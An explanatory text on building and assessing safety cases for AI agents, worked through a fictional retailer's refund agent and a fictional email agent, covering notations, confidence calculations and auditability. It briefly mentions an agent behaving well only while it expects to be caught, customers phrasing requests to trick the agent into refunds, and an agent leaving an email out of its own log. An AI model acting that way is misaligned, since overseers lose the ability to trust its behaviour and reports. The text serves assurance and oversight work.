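The other widely used notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. A claim corresponds to a GSN goal and evidence to a solution, and the notations differ only slightly, in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis. GSN users focus on the structure, so that a reader can get the gist from the diagram, while CAE users focus on justifying each step, sometimes at length. CAE offers building blocks for single steps, such as splitting a claim by component or by operating environment, and gives the conditions under which each split is valid. GSN's patterns cover larger stretches of argument, and the conditions under which they are valid are harder to state. The worked example in *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, follows CAE principles.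 Either notation would work for the refund agent.

Diagrams are not essential. Rushby writes arguments as structured text in which every step has the same logical form:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

Here c is the claim and each p is a premise, which may be evidence or a lower claim. True premises guarantee the claim in a *deductive* step but only make it likely in an *inductive* one. Any step from an agent's test results to its future behaviour is inductive, so a reviewer has to judge how strong it is.

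Rushby tried this form on part of DO-178C and found a problem in the guidelines. The argument needed the premise that the software's requirements contain nothing beyond what the wider system requires. One objective seemed from its title to supply this premise, but its explanatory text describes the reverse check, that everything the system requires appears in the software's requirements. Software with an extra, unwanted function could therefore pass. This is a single example from a supporter of assurance cases, but it shows how spelling out a step can reveal a gap in a document that many experts had already read. Rushby was working in text, so the benefit seems to come from stating the steps, not from drawing them as shapes.

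### Four kinds of claim that can support a grant

Neither notation specifies what to argue. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four categories of argument for advanced AI. It focuses on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but the categories also suit smaller harms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and provides a more detailed list of claims, arguments and evidence.

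**The agent cannot cause the harm.** Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how the agent could cause the harm and designs simpler tasks that the agent would have to manage first. Developers then train the agent on those tasks, in case it has an ability it is not showing. If it still fails, it probably cannot cause the harm. The argument fails if the red team overlooks a method, or if someone later gives the agent better software tools. It also expires when a more capable model arrives, much as AISI's judgement about internet access did. Inability arguments rarely help justify a grant, because a principal gives an agent authority over something it is able to do. The retailer, for example, cannot argue that its agent is incapable of composing a £5,000 refund.

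**Outside limits bound the harm.** A control argument accepts that the agent is able to cause harm and relies on barriers around it. The barriers Lee and colleagues list include limits on which tools the agent can call, which data and networks it can reach, and whether it can operate physical equipment. The evidence comes from inspecting the barriers and trying to get past them. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautiously assuming that some agents and users will look for the best way around them. A control argument fails if there is a way past the barriers that nobody tested. For example, if the retailer's software checks each refund separately, three refunds of £200 on one order would get past a £200 limit. A barrier also doesn't prevent harm within the limit, such as a £150 refund to someone who is lying.

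**The agent behaves reliably.** A trustworthiness argument is that the agent will not cause the harm, even though it could. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tests, plus some reason to expect the same in use. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this expectation can fail. In *distribution shift*, real conditions differ from test conditions, for instance because thousands of users try harder to trick the agent than a few testers did. *Black swans* are inputs so rare that testers never meet them, but that do turn up in heavy use. A more capable agent might also behave well only while it expects misbehaviour to be caught, and they thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

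Lee and colleagues count both a model's trained refusals and its genuine lack of ability as "intrinsic" limits. When deciding on a permission, it is better to separate the two, because an agent that has learned to refuse suspicious requests can still pay them, and a customer may find wording that makes it do so. The retailer should therefore treat trained refusal as a claim about behaviour and test it accordingly.

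In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge the agent to be safe and that assess other systems at least as reliably as human decision-makers do. The developer needs evidence that the advisers are accurate and honest, and this evidence is a trustworthiness argument with the same weaknesses as any other. An adviser built on the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes. Most firms already rely on a human version of this argument when they accept a supplier's assurance or an auditor's opinion. Lee and colleagues advise checking that such experts come from varied backgrounds, explain their reasoning and admit their uncertainty.

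Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four categories in this order as AI became more powerful. The argument for an ordinary business grant will usually combine the second and third, using barriers to cap the size of any loss and behavioural tests to show that losses are rare.

### Templates for AI systems

The 2026 templates from Lee and colleagues combine a type of claim with a suitable form of argument and the evidence it needs. Some claims apply only within stated conditions, for example that a system is safe with text input from authorised employees. Others are comparative, such as a claim that a new version is at least as safe as the last. A third kind sets a threshold. In one example, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25, and nearly all the difficulty in such an argument is in how the score was estimated.

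The templates respond to three weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found in the studies they reviewed:

- Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was itself acceptable. The retailer would make this mistake if it argued that the agent is as careful as its staff without knowing how many improper refunds the staff approve.
- Many did not explain what made their evidence good enough, such as how recent it was, how much it covered, or whether the people who gathered it were independent.
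- At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release.

A completed template must therefore include the baseline or threshold, the standards for the evidence, and the events that require a new check. Lee and colleagues demonstrate the method on an AI system that evaluates government tenders. One demonstration by the method's designers shows that people can use it, but not that it catches more errors than a careful essay would.

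### The refund agent's argument

The tree below is a first attempt at the retailer's argument. Indentation replaces the arrows, and the labels are the usual GSN ones: goal (G), context (C), assumption (A), strategy (S), justification (J) and solution (Sn). Both the retailer and the evidence are fictional.

```
G1  The agent is acceptably safe to issue refunds of up to £200
    without human approval.
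    C1  Setting: the retailer's website.
    C2  "Acceptably safe": improper refunds cost at most £2,500 a month.
    C3  "Improper": the customer was not entitled to the refund.
    C4  "The agent": its model, instructions and tools on 20 January 2026.
    A1  The agent receives at most 10,000 requests a month.
```

S1  The argument uses the largest loss per request, the number of
        losses, and the retailer's ability to stop them.
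        J1  One request in 800 is 12.5 a month. At £200 each, that
            costs £2,500.

G2  No request leads to more than £200 in refunds without
            human approval.
            Sn1  Test report on the software in front of the payment
                 service, including attempts to split a large refund.

G3  In any month, at most one request in 800 leads to an
            improper refund.
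            Sn2  Test report on the agent, showing no improper
                 refunds in 3,000 cases.

        G4  The agent cannot change its own limit.
            Sn3  List of the agent's access rights.

        G5  The agent in use is the one that the retailer tested.
            Sn4  Daily comparison of model, instructions and tools
                 with the tested version.

        G6  The finance team will notice if improper refunds exceed
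            £2,500 in a month.
            [undeveloped]
```

G2 and G4 are control claims, and G3 is a claim about behaviour. G5 is needed because the test results are no use if the retailer has changed the agent since the tests. The arithmetic in J1 leaves no margin, which would normally worry a reviewer, but it assumes that every improper refund is for the full £200. Many will be smaller, so there is some margin in practice.

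G6 is undeveloped because nobody at the retailer has tested whether the finance team can recognise an improper refund. When a customer lies convincingly about a torn coat, the refund looks the same in the accounts as a genuine one. The decision record did not reveal this problem. Its conditions for withdrawal depend on the finance team finding improper refunds, and a reader would assume that the team could.

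### Finding the weak step

One of the other steps in the refund tree is much weaker than it looks. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises reviewers to understand the argument first, then check its form, then ask whether the author has explained enough, and only then attack it. The refund tree passes the form check because it has no loops and every branch ends in evidence or an open marker.

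A reviewer attacks a step by looking for circumstances in which the support is true but the claim is false. The working group gives the example of concluding that a driver must be breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph. That conclusion fails if the car is on a private road. Such circumstances are hard to find for G4, because the agent cannot change its limit if the access list is accurate. They are easier to find for G3. Even if 3,000 cases are enough to support such a low error rate when they resemble live requests, the agent could pass all of them and still do much worse in use if live requests are harder to judge.

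The working group also tells reviewers to examine the evidence itself, so the reviewer opens the test report. The testers took their 3,000 cases from last year's requests, which was sensible and quick because staff had already settled those and the right answers were on file. But a customer who lied successfully last year counts as honest in the test set, so the agent passes that case by believing the same lie. Last year's customers were also writing to human staff, so none of them had learned what the agent accepts.

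The evidence therefore covers honest customers fairly well but dishonest ones badly, and this gap could easily be enough to make the argument fail. If one live request in 100 is dishonest and the agent approves half of those, it will make 50 improper refunds a month, four times as many as G3 allows.

The author can repair the structure by following another of the working group's rules, that the goal directly above a piece of evidence should claim only what that evidence shows. G3 then needs two goals beneath it:

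```
G3  In any month, at most one request in 800 leads to an
    improper refund.
    S2  Argue from the test cases to live requests.
```

        G3.1  The agent made no improper refund in the 3,000 test cases.
              Sn2  Test report on the agent.

        G3.2  Live requests are no harder to judge than the test cases.
              [undeveloped]
              Challenge: Dishonest customers may learn what the
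              agent accepts.
```

The challenge comes from the retailer's decision record, which lists it among the expected consequences. The same record cites the tests as adequate grounds for the limit. If dishonest customers learn what the agent accepts, live requests will become harder than the test cases, and the tests will no longer be adequate. Both entries were in the same table, but its format did not require anyone to compare them. The tree shows the first as an objection to the second. Nobody has yet gathered evidence for the objection, so under the working group's rules it casts doubt on G3.2 without defeating it.

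The tree made this flaw easier to find by giving the step from tests to live requests its own place, where a reviewer could object to it without disputing the whole decision. Using GSN did not guarantee that anyone would find the flaw. The first tree followed the rules about shapes and arrows, and an author determined to keep the £200 limit could have left G3 unchanged.

The retailer can now work on G3.2 directly by paying people to try to cheat the agent, or by having staff investigate a random sample of live refunds, which would also help with G6. It could also lower the limit to £50. The tolerance would then cover 50 improper refunds a month, or one request in 200, so much weaker test evidence would be enough. The retailer rejected £50 in the decision record because staff would have to approve too many refunds, but it was comparing £50 with a £200 limit that the tests seemed to support.

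## How much confidence an argument deserves

Readers of the retailer's argument need to know how often the agent will make improper refunds and how confident to be in the argument. The two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as percentages. "One request in 1,000 leads to an improper refund" is a claim about harm. Confidence is how strong the grounds are for believing such a claim. A new shop may expect to lose only 0.1% of its stock to theft but have little evidence for that figure, while a shop that has counted its stock every week for years can be almost certain that it loses 2%.

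### What 3,000 clean tests show

The retailer's test result gives a figure for harm. Suppose that every request has the same probability *p* of leading to an improper refund. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 tests is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which shrinks as *p* grows. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

or about one request in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of 3,000 tests would come out clean. Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound. At 10,000 requests a month it allows about 10 improper refunds, which cost £2,000 if each is for the full £200. The retailer tolerates £2,500, so the head of customer operations was right to think that 3,000 tests were enough in number.

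The margin is small, however. A single improper refund in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, or 16 improper refunds a month, costing £3,200. The tests may already include one that went uncounted, since customers who lied successfully last year are counted as honest in the test set. The £2,000 is also an average, whereas goal G3 in the retailer's argument sets a limit for "any month". An agent that averages ten improper refunds a month will make 13 or more in about one month in five by chance. Both problems shrink if most improper refunds are well below £200.

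Industries with stricter targets cannot rely on this kind of calculation alone. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that testing for this would take around 115,000 years. They also estimate that, with no other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without one. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 clean tests, the retailer has roughly even odds of getting through the next 3,000 requests, or nine days, without an improper refund.

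Aircraft makers do better because they also know how engineers designed and checked the software. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. The retailer has much less evidence to draw on. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems, and their approach requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large language model.

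### Why an adversary breaks the calculation

The calculation treats the tests and the live requests as random draws from the same pool. This is roughly true of requests from honest customers, who do not choose their problems to suit the agent, but not of requests from dishonest customers, who look for whatever works and then repeat it.

Suppose that one unusual way of describing a missing parcel always fools the agent into giving a refund, and that it turns up by accident in one request out of 50,000. There is only a 6% chance that any of the 3,000 tests includes this wording, and even 30,000 tests on old requests would more likely than not miss it. In ordinary use, it would cost the retailer one refund every five months. Then a customer notices that it works and posts it online, and 50 people use it in the following month. The retailer loses up to £10,000, although the agent has not changed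 since it passed the tests.

The £2,000 bound therefore holds only if future requests resemble the tests, and the "95%" does not cover any doubt about that. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the two kinds of uncertainty:

R = P × R_right + (1 − P) × R_wrong

Here P is confidence in the argument, R_right is the risk if the argument is correct, and R_wrong is the risk if there is no such argument to rely on. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that live requests resemble the tests, and would lose £10,000 a month if they did not. Its overall risk is then 0.9 × £2,000 + 0.1 × £10,000, or £2,800 a month. This exceeds its £2,500 tolerance, even though losses would stay within the tolerance if the argument were correct. The retailer would need about 94% confidence to bring its overall risk down to £2,500.

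### Confidence arguments for single links

A single confidence figure for a whole argument does not show which parts are doubtful. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) propose a separate confidence argument for each important link. They complain that safety cases mix claims about the system with anything else that might reassure a reader, which makes the arguments ramble and their gaps easy to miss. In their scheme, the safety argument covers only how the system's hazards are dealt with, and the confidence arguments give the reasons for believing it.

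A small black rectangle on a line of a GSN diagram marks a link that has a confidence argument. If the link joins a claim to the claims beneath it, the author has to show that the lower claims are enough to support the higher one. If it joins a claim to its context, such as a list of hazards, the author has to show that the context is accurate and right for this system. If it joins a claim to evidence, the author has to show that the evidence is trustworthy and appropriate.

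In each confidence argument, the author gives the grounds for accepting the link, identifies what is still unknown, and explains why the remaining gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps *assurance deficits*. An author can justify a gap by showing that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the argument would still hold if it did. In their insulin pump example, the argument relies on a design document that a word processor might have corrupted. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such faults, and because tests on the real pump would reveal an error in the document.

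The same defence would fail on both counts for the retailer's test report, where the gap is that nobody knows how many of the past refunds went to liars. Contrary evidence very probably exists, and it would undermine the rest of the argument, because one mislabelled case raises the upper bound from £2,000 to £3,200. Hawkins and colleagues suggest four remedies: changing the system's design, restricting its use, adding an independent line of argument, or gathering more evidence. For the retailer, a £50 limit would restrict the system's use, and investigating the refunds in the test set afresh would provide more evidence.

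Researchers disagree about whether confidence needs its own argument. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) holds that if an author has justified every premise and inference, confidence in the conclusion follows automatically. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, treats a clear separation between risk arguments and confidence arguments as a key to a compelling case. Both sides want the reasons written down and disagree mostly about where. Separation probably helps most in large cases. Even there, Hawkins and colleagues admit that a confidence argument for every link may be impractical, and they advise starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. Their only evidence that separation makes arguments clearer and shorter is their own preliminary experience.

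### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation starts from the doubts. Its proponents hold that a claim earns belief only as people remove the reasons for doubting it, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, apply it to assurance cases. They call a specific reason for doubt a *defeater* and distinguish three kinds, which they illustrate with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

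- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. Tweety is a penguin.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is really a bat.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but breaks the step to the claim. Tweety is a bird of a flying species but is too young to fly.

Their main example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no user errors. They list six specific doubts and consider four removed. They still doubt whether the test users and the conditions of use were typical. They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and stress that it is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

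The table applies their method to goal G3 of the refund agent, the claim that at most one request in 800 leads to an improper refund.

| Doubt | Kind | State |
|---|---|---|
| An audit of live refunds would find a higher rate. | Rebutting | Open: nobody has done one |
| Staff wrongly approved some of the refunds in the test set. | Undermining | Open |
| The retailer tested a different version of the agent. | Undermining | Removed by the daily comparison |
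| 3,000 cases are too few. | Undercutting | Removed by the calculation above, if the other doubts fall |
| Live customers lie more often than the customers in the test set. | Undercutting | Open |
| Dishonest customers learn what the agent accepts. | Undercutting | Open |

The score is 2|6, but the list of doubts is more useful because the score gives every doubt the same weight. An author could add ten trivial doubts, remove them all and report 12|16 with the same four problems still open. Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in the doubts that remain than in the total. Their approach also explains why more of the same evidence can add little. In their view, a passed test has no meaning on its own until someone can name the doubt it removes. Testing on another 3,000 old requests would remove none of the four remaining doubts.

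### Assurance 2.0 step by step

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, combines a search for doubts with a strict test of an argument's logic and an optional calculation of confidence.

Assessing an argument starts with its logic. A *valid* argument has one top claim, no disconnected parts, and evidence or stated assumptions at the bottom of every branch. A *sound* argument is valid and has true premises. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the one above, something is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. A *side-claim* closes such a gap by stating what else must be true for the step to work. For example, an argument that goes through the hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list includes every hazard, alone and in combination.

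The retailer has already made one such repair by adding G3.2, the claim that live requests are no harder to judge than the test cases. But the step from tests to live requests is still inductive, because an unsafe agent could have passed 3,000 tests by luck. To make it deductive, the retailer would have to put the statistics into the claim, as in "we have 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 800". Reviewers could then see the remaining doubt.

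To weigh evidence, Assurance 2.0 separates what someone measured from the useful conclusion they want to draw. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes came back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that these figures covered only planes that had survived. Planes hit in the engine had mostly not returned, so the engine needed the armour, even though the fuselage was more densely hit on the planes that came back. The retailer's archive has a similar gap, because it identifies only the lies that staff caught.

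Good evidence should also be much more likely if the claim is true than if the opposite, or *counter-claim*, is true. One measure of this comes from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

weight = log [ P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | counter-claim) ]

The archive tests add almost no weight to the claim that the agent resists dishonest customers. An agent that is easy to fool would pass them about as often as one that is not, so the ratio is close to 1. The retailer could also pay people to make 100 attempts to cheat the agent. An agent that falls for one attempt in 1,000 would resist all 100 about 90% of the time, while one that falls for one in 20 would do so only 0.6% of the time. If all 100 attempts failed, the ratio would be about 150, so the retailer would learn far more about dishonest customers from them than from the 3,000 archive tests.

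Developers and reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, partly to guard against confirmation bias. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, and somebody has to investigate it. If the doubt is correct, the developers must change the argument or the system, or show that the problem is too small to matter. If it is mistaken, they keep it in the case with the answer so that later reviewers do not have to raise it again. Until they settle the doubt, the claim under attack counts as "unsupported" rather than false, because a bad reason for a claim does not make the claim untrue.

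Some doubts will remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *residual doubts* and sort by the risk they pose. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developers have to deal with it. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. For example, ten might be acceptable but 100 might not be. Minor doubts are *manageable* if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. *Negligible* doubts would not matter even in large numbers. The only doubts allowed in the final case are negligible ones and manageable minor ones.

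The standard for the whole case is *indefeasibility*. An argument meets it when the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, had already made this a condition of a compelling argument. It also gives people a point at which they can stop looking for doubts, which eliminative argumentation leaves to judgement. The standard is very demanding, and nobody can prove that they have met it, because there may be doubts that nobody has thought of. The argument for the refund agent clearly fails it, because a report that customers were sharing a successful lie would be credible and would change the decision at once.

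### From five claims to one number

The retailer's top claim depends on five others: the cap on each request, the rate of improper refunds, the agent's inability to change its own limit, the match between the tested agent and the live one, and the finance team's ability to notice losses. Suppose that the retailer completes its argument and a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five. All five must be true. If they are independent, confidence in all of them together is

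0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

If an argument depends on five claims that each deserve 95% confidence, and the claims are not independent, confidence in the whole argument may be as low as 75%. That happens when the 5% of doubt about each claim concerns a different situation, so that the doubts add up to 25%. If all five claims would fail in the same situations, confidence in the argument would be 95%. A reader who sees "95%" beside every claim could easily assume that the whole argument deserves 95% too.

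Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in each claim, or adding up the doubts, for arguments in general. They stopped because both calculations lower the overall confidence with every added claim, whatever it contributes. An author who carefully split one claim into ten would get a lower score than one who left it whole. In their December 2025 method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims.

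The main example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but might do so after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. Because the two methods work differently, each should remove doubts that the other leaves. If they are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. This figure is then multiplied by the confidence that the methods really are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%.

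This last figure is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which is odd because a second check should not make anyone less confident. The method multiplies as though no support would remain if the side-claim were false. That is cautious, but it could lead a firm to drop a useful check to improve its score.

The relationship between the supporting claims greatly affects how much confidence an argument deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the results of different calculations for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

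| How the supporting claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, with unknown dependence | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each judged as if the earlier ones hold | Multiply the adjusted confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
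| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Picking the wrong row causes a larger error than misjudging a confidence by a few points. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that the semantics of GSN "remain largely informal", so the notation is little help with the choice. Two goals beneath a third look the same in a GSN diagram whether they are independent checks or two halves of one requirement.

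The refund agent's five claims belong in the first three rows, because the grant is unsafe if any of them fails. Bloomfield and Rushby treat an AI example in the same way. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim required monitoring to detect new cyberattacks within a day (48% confidence), staff to update the safety case within five days (81%), and the developer to take the system offline within another day (56%). Each step depends on the one before, so confidence in the whole claim is the product of the three figures, about 22%, which is much lower than the confidence in any single step.

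### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway's NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), examined 12 of the many methods researchers had proposed for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian belief networks, in which the probability of each item depends on the items linked to it. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. One used weighted averages.

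Graydon and Holloway first looked for evidence that the techniques gave trustworthy answers. Most of the proposals offered only a worked example with a plausible result. One included an experiment on 31 master's students, but the experimenters apparently used the same data to set up the technique and to evaluate it. Another included a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey did not test whether it did.

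They then tried to make each technique fail by reproducing its original example where they could, changing some of the inputs, and checking whether the new answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules as far as possible to avoid being accused of misusing the technique. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one.

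In six techniques for measuring confidence in an argument, a lot of good evidence could hide bad evidence. One test used an argument that a system had dealt with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard strongly negative, the score for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. An engineer who relied on that score might never investigate the hazard.

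Three techniques were sensitive to how an author divided the hazards. Graydon and Holloway took a 21-hazard argument with one piece of negative evidence and described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although the system and the evidence about its behaviour stayed the same.

One Bayesian technique produced perhaps the strangest results. Its original example had 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and about 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86%. Someone almost certain that the engineers had missed hazards would therefore be nearly as confident that the system was safe.

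Another technique rated the list of hazards using answers to questions about who had prepared and checked it. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who worked independently, reported to a named manager and had attended the right workshops. There was plenty of information about their competence, and it all showed that they were incompetent. Every question could still be answered favourably, so the technique could give the list a very high rating.

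These cases show that the techniques can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might be useful despite some bad results, but they say its supporters must show that it is. They conclude that nobody should rely on such numbers to decide whether to put a critical system into service unless there is strong, direct evidence that the numbers are trustworthy.

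### Whether the 2025 method answers NASA

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method is not susceptible to these counterexamples, mainly because they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. Reviewers would reject an argument with 0.1% confidence in its list of hazards before anyone did the calculation.

The improved arithmetic also handles the example of the hazard list. The method treats the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiplies by the confidence in it. If confidence that the system deals with the known hazards is 90% and confidence that the list is complete is 85%, overall confidence is 76.5%. If confidence in the list is close to zero, overall confidence is too.

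The reply on hidden bad evidence is weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their calculations are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If 19 of 20 equally weighted claims have 95% confidence and the other has 60%, the average is still 93%. They rely on reviewers to catch clearly false claims before the calculation, and on assessors to notice the low figure for a claim that is only doubtful. Both seem reasonable, but the protection then comes from people rather than from the final number.

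Bloomfield and Rushby also dismiss the problem of arbitrary divisions a little too quickly. With two claims at 95% and 50%, the average confidence is 72.5%. If an author splits the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and confidence in the smaller claims would change. Their own method offers a better answer because it allows weights. If the ten new claims share the weight of the old one, the result stays at 72.5%. But the author chooses the weights, so an author who wants a high score can give the stronger claims more weight.

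The method leaves NASA's main objection unanswered. Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence that different assessors reach similar scores, that acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no tests of these claims, and they acknowledge that practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) found people sceptical that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

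The 2025 method is therefore better reasoned than most of its predecessors, but it remains unproven as a basis for granting authority. Its designers present the numbers only as a supplement to the logic and the search for doubts, useful mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work would help.

The retailer could use them in this way now, although Bloomfield and Rushby would not put a final figure on an argument in which two claims still have no support. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in four of the five claims but only 50% confident in the claim about the rate of improper refunds, because of the doubts about dishonest customers. Multiplying the five figures gives an overall confidence of 41%. Raising confidence in the other four claims to 99% would increase the total to only 48%, while raising confidence in the weak claim alone to 90% would increase it to 73%. The retailer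 should therefore pay people to try to cheat the agent before it spends more on checking access rights. The advice would be the same if the reviewer's confidence in the weak claim had started at 30% or 70%.

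## What an outsider needs in order to check a claim

So far, the people checking the retailer's argument have worked for the retailer. They could open the test report and ask the testers where the 3,000 cases came from. Suppose the retailer's insurer sends an auditor who took no part in setting the £200 limit and has no particular reason to believe anyone at the firm. A grant is *inspectable* if someone in the auditor's position can check it using records they can obtain. A well-written rationale is not enough, because the auditor has to find out whether its statements are true.

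Some statements are too vague for an auditor to check. If the retailer states only that its agent is "safe", nobody can say which records would prove it wrong.

### Four things to settle in advance

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent *auditable* if the auditor can obtain the records and if four things are settled before anyone reaches a verdict:

- **Policy:** the rule that the agent is supposed to meet, and which version of it.
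- **Scope:** the actions and the period that the claim covers.
- **Records:** the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each one.
- **Decision rule:** what the records must show for each verdict.

The approach comes from accountancy. Before accountants agree to vouch for a company's statement, they ask whether there are suitable criteria for judging it and whether they can get the evidence. Settling these points early also prevents a firm from adjusting the claim to fit the records after looking at them.

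An auditor checking the claim that every action in scope met the policy can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions met the policy. Otherwise, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record so that the firm can keep it next time.

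### Five states of evidence about an agent's emails

Zhao describes an example firm whose agent reads the documents in one case folder, summarises them and emails them to people. The records were made up for teaching, and no agent was involved. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The firm's original statement can be turned into an auditable claim about March 2026, using version 3 of a rule called P-7. The rule covers emails with attachments to addresses outside the firm. Each such email must fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved beforehand, and the grant must name the recipient and identify each exact file. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments.

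Three records matter, and each is written by a different system. The agent writes its own log. An *authorisation server*, which issues grants, logs each one. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. These show that the agent may email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and that someone has configured an approval step. They do not show what the agent did, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

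In **State B**, three records agree about one email on 4 March. The authorisation server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the file match in all three records. This email met the policy, but the records must also match for every other email that month to support the claim.

**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed a file to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the user in the agent's own chat window, but the authorisation server's log has no grant for the email. If that log is complete, nobody authorised the email in the way the policy requires, and this alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may well have wanted to send it.

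In **State D**, no surviving record shows a grant for another email, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. An outsider can't reach a verdict on the extra email until another record identifies the sender.

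In states C and E, someone doing an ordinary review might have stopped at the agent's log, where they would have found a confirmation and a valid signature.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support a claim

Auditors of company accounts already test whether recorded events happened and whether any are missing. Agents make this harder because the agent's software often writes the only record of what the agent did, including the approvals it received. Zhao therefore adds three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent, and proves that each is necessary. For the proof, Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, and that independent systems, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them.

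All three proofs use the same argument. If two versions of March leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, an auditor who has only the records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

**Coverage.** An auditor needs evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, usually a record that the agent does not write. Suppose the auditor has no such evidence and is checking the claim that every email the agent sent in March was proper. If the agent had sent one improper email and left it out of its log, the auditor's records would be the same as if every email had been proper. The auditor therefore cannot conclude that the claim is supported, even if it is true.

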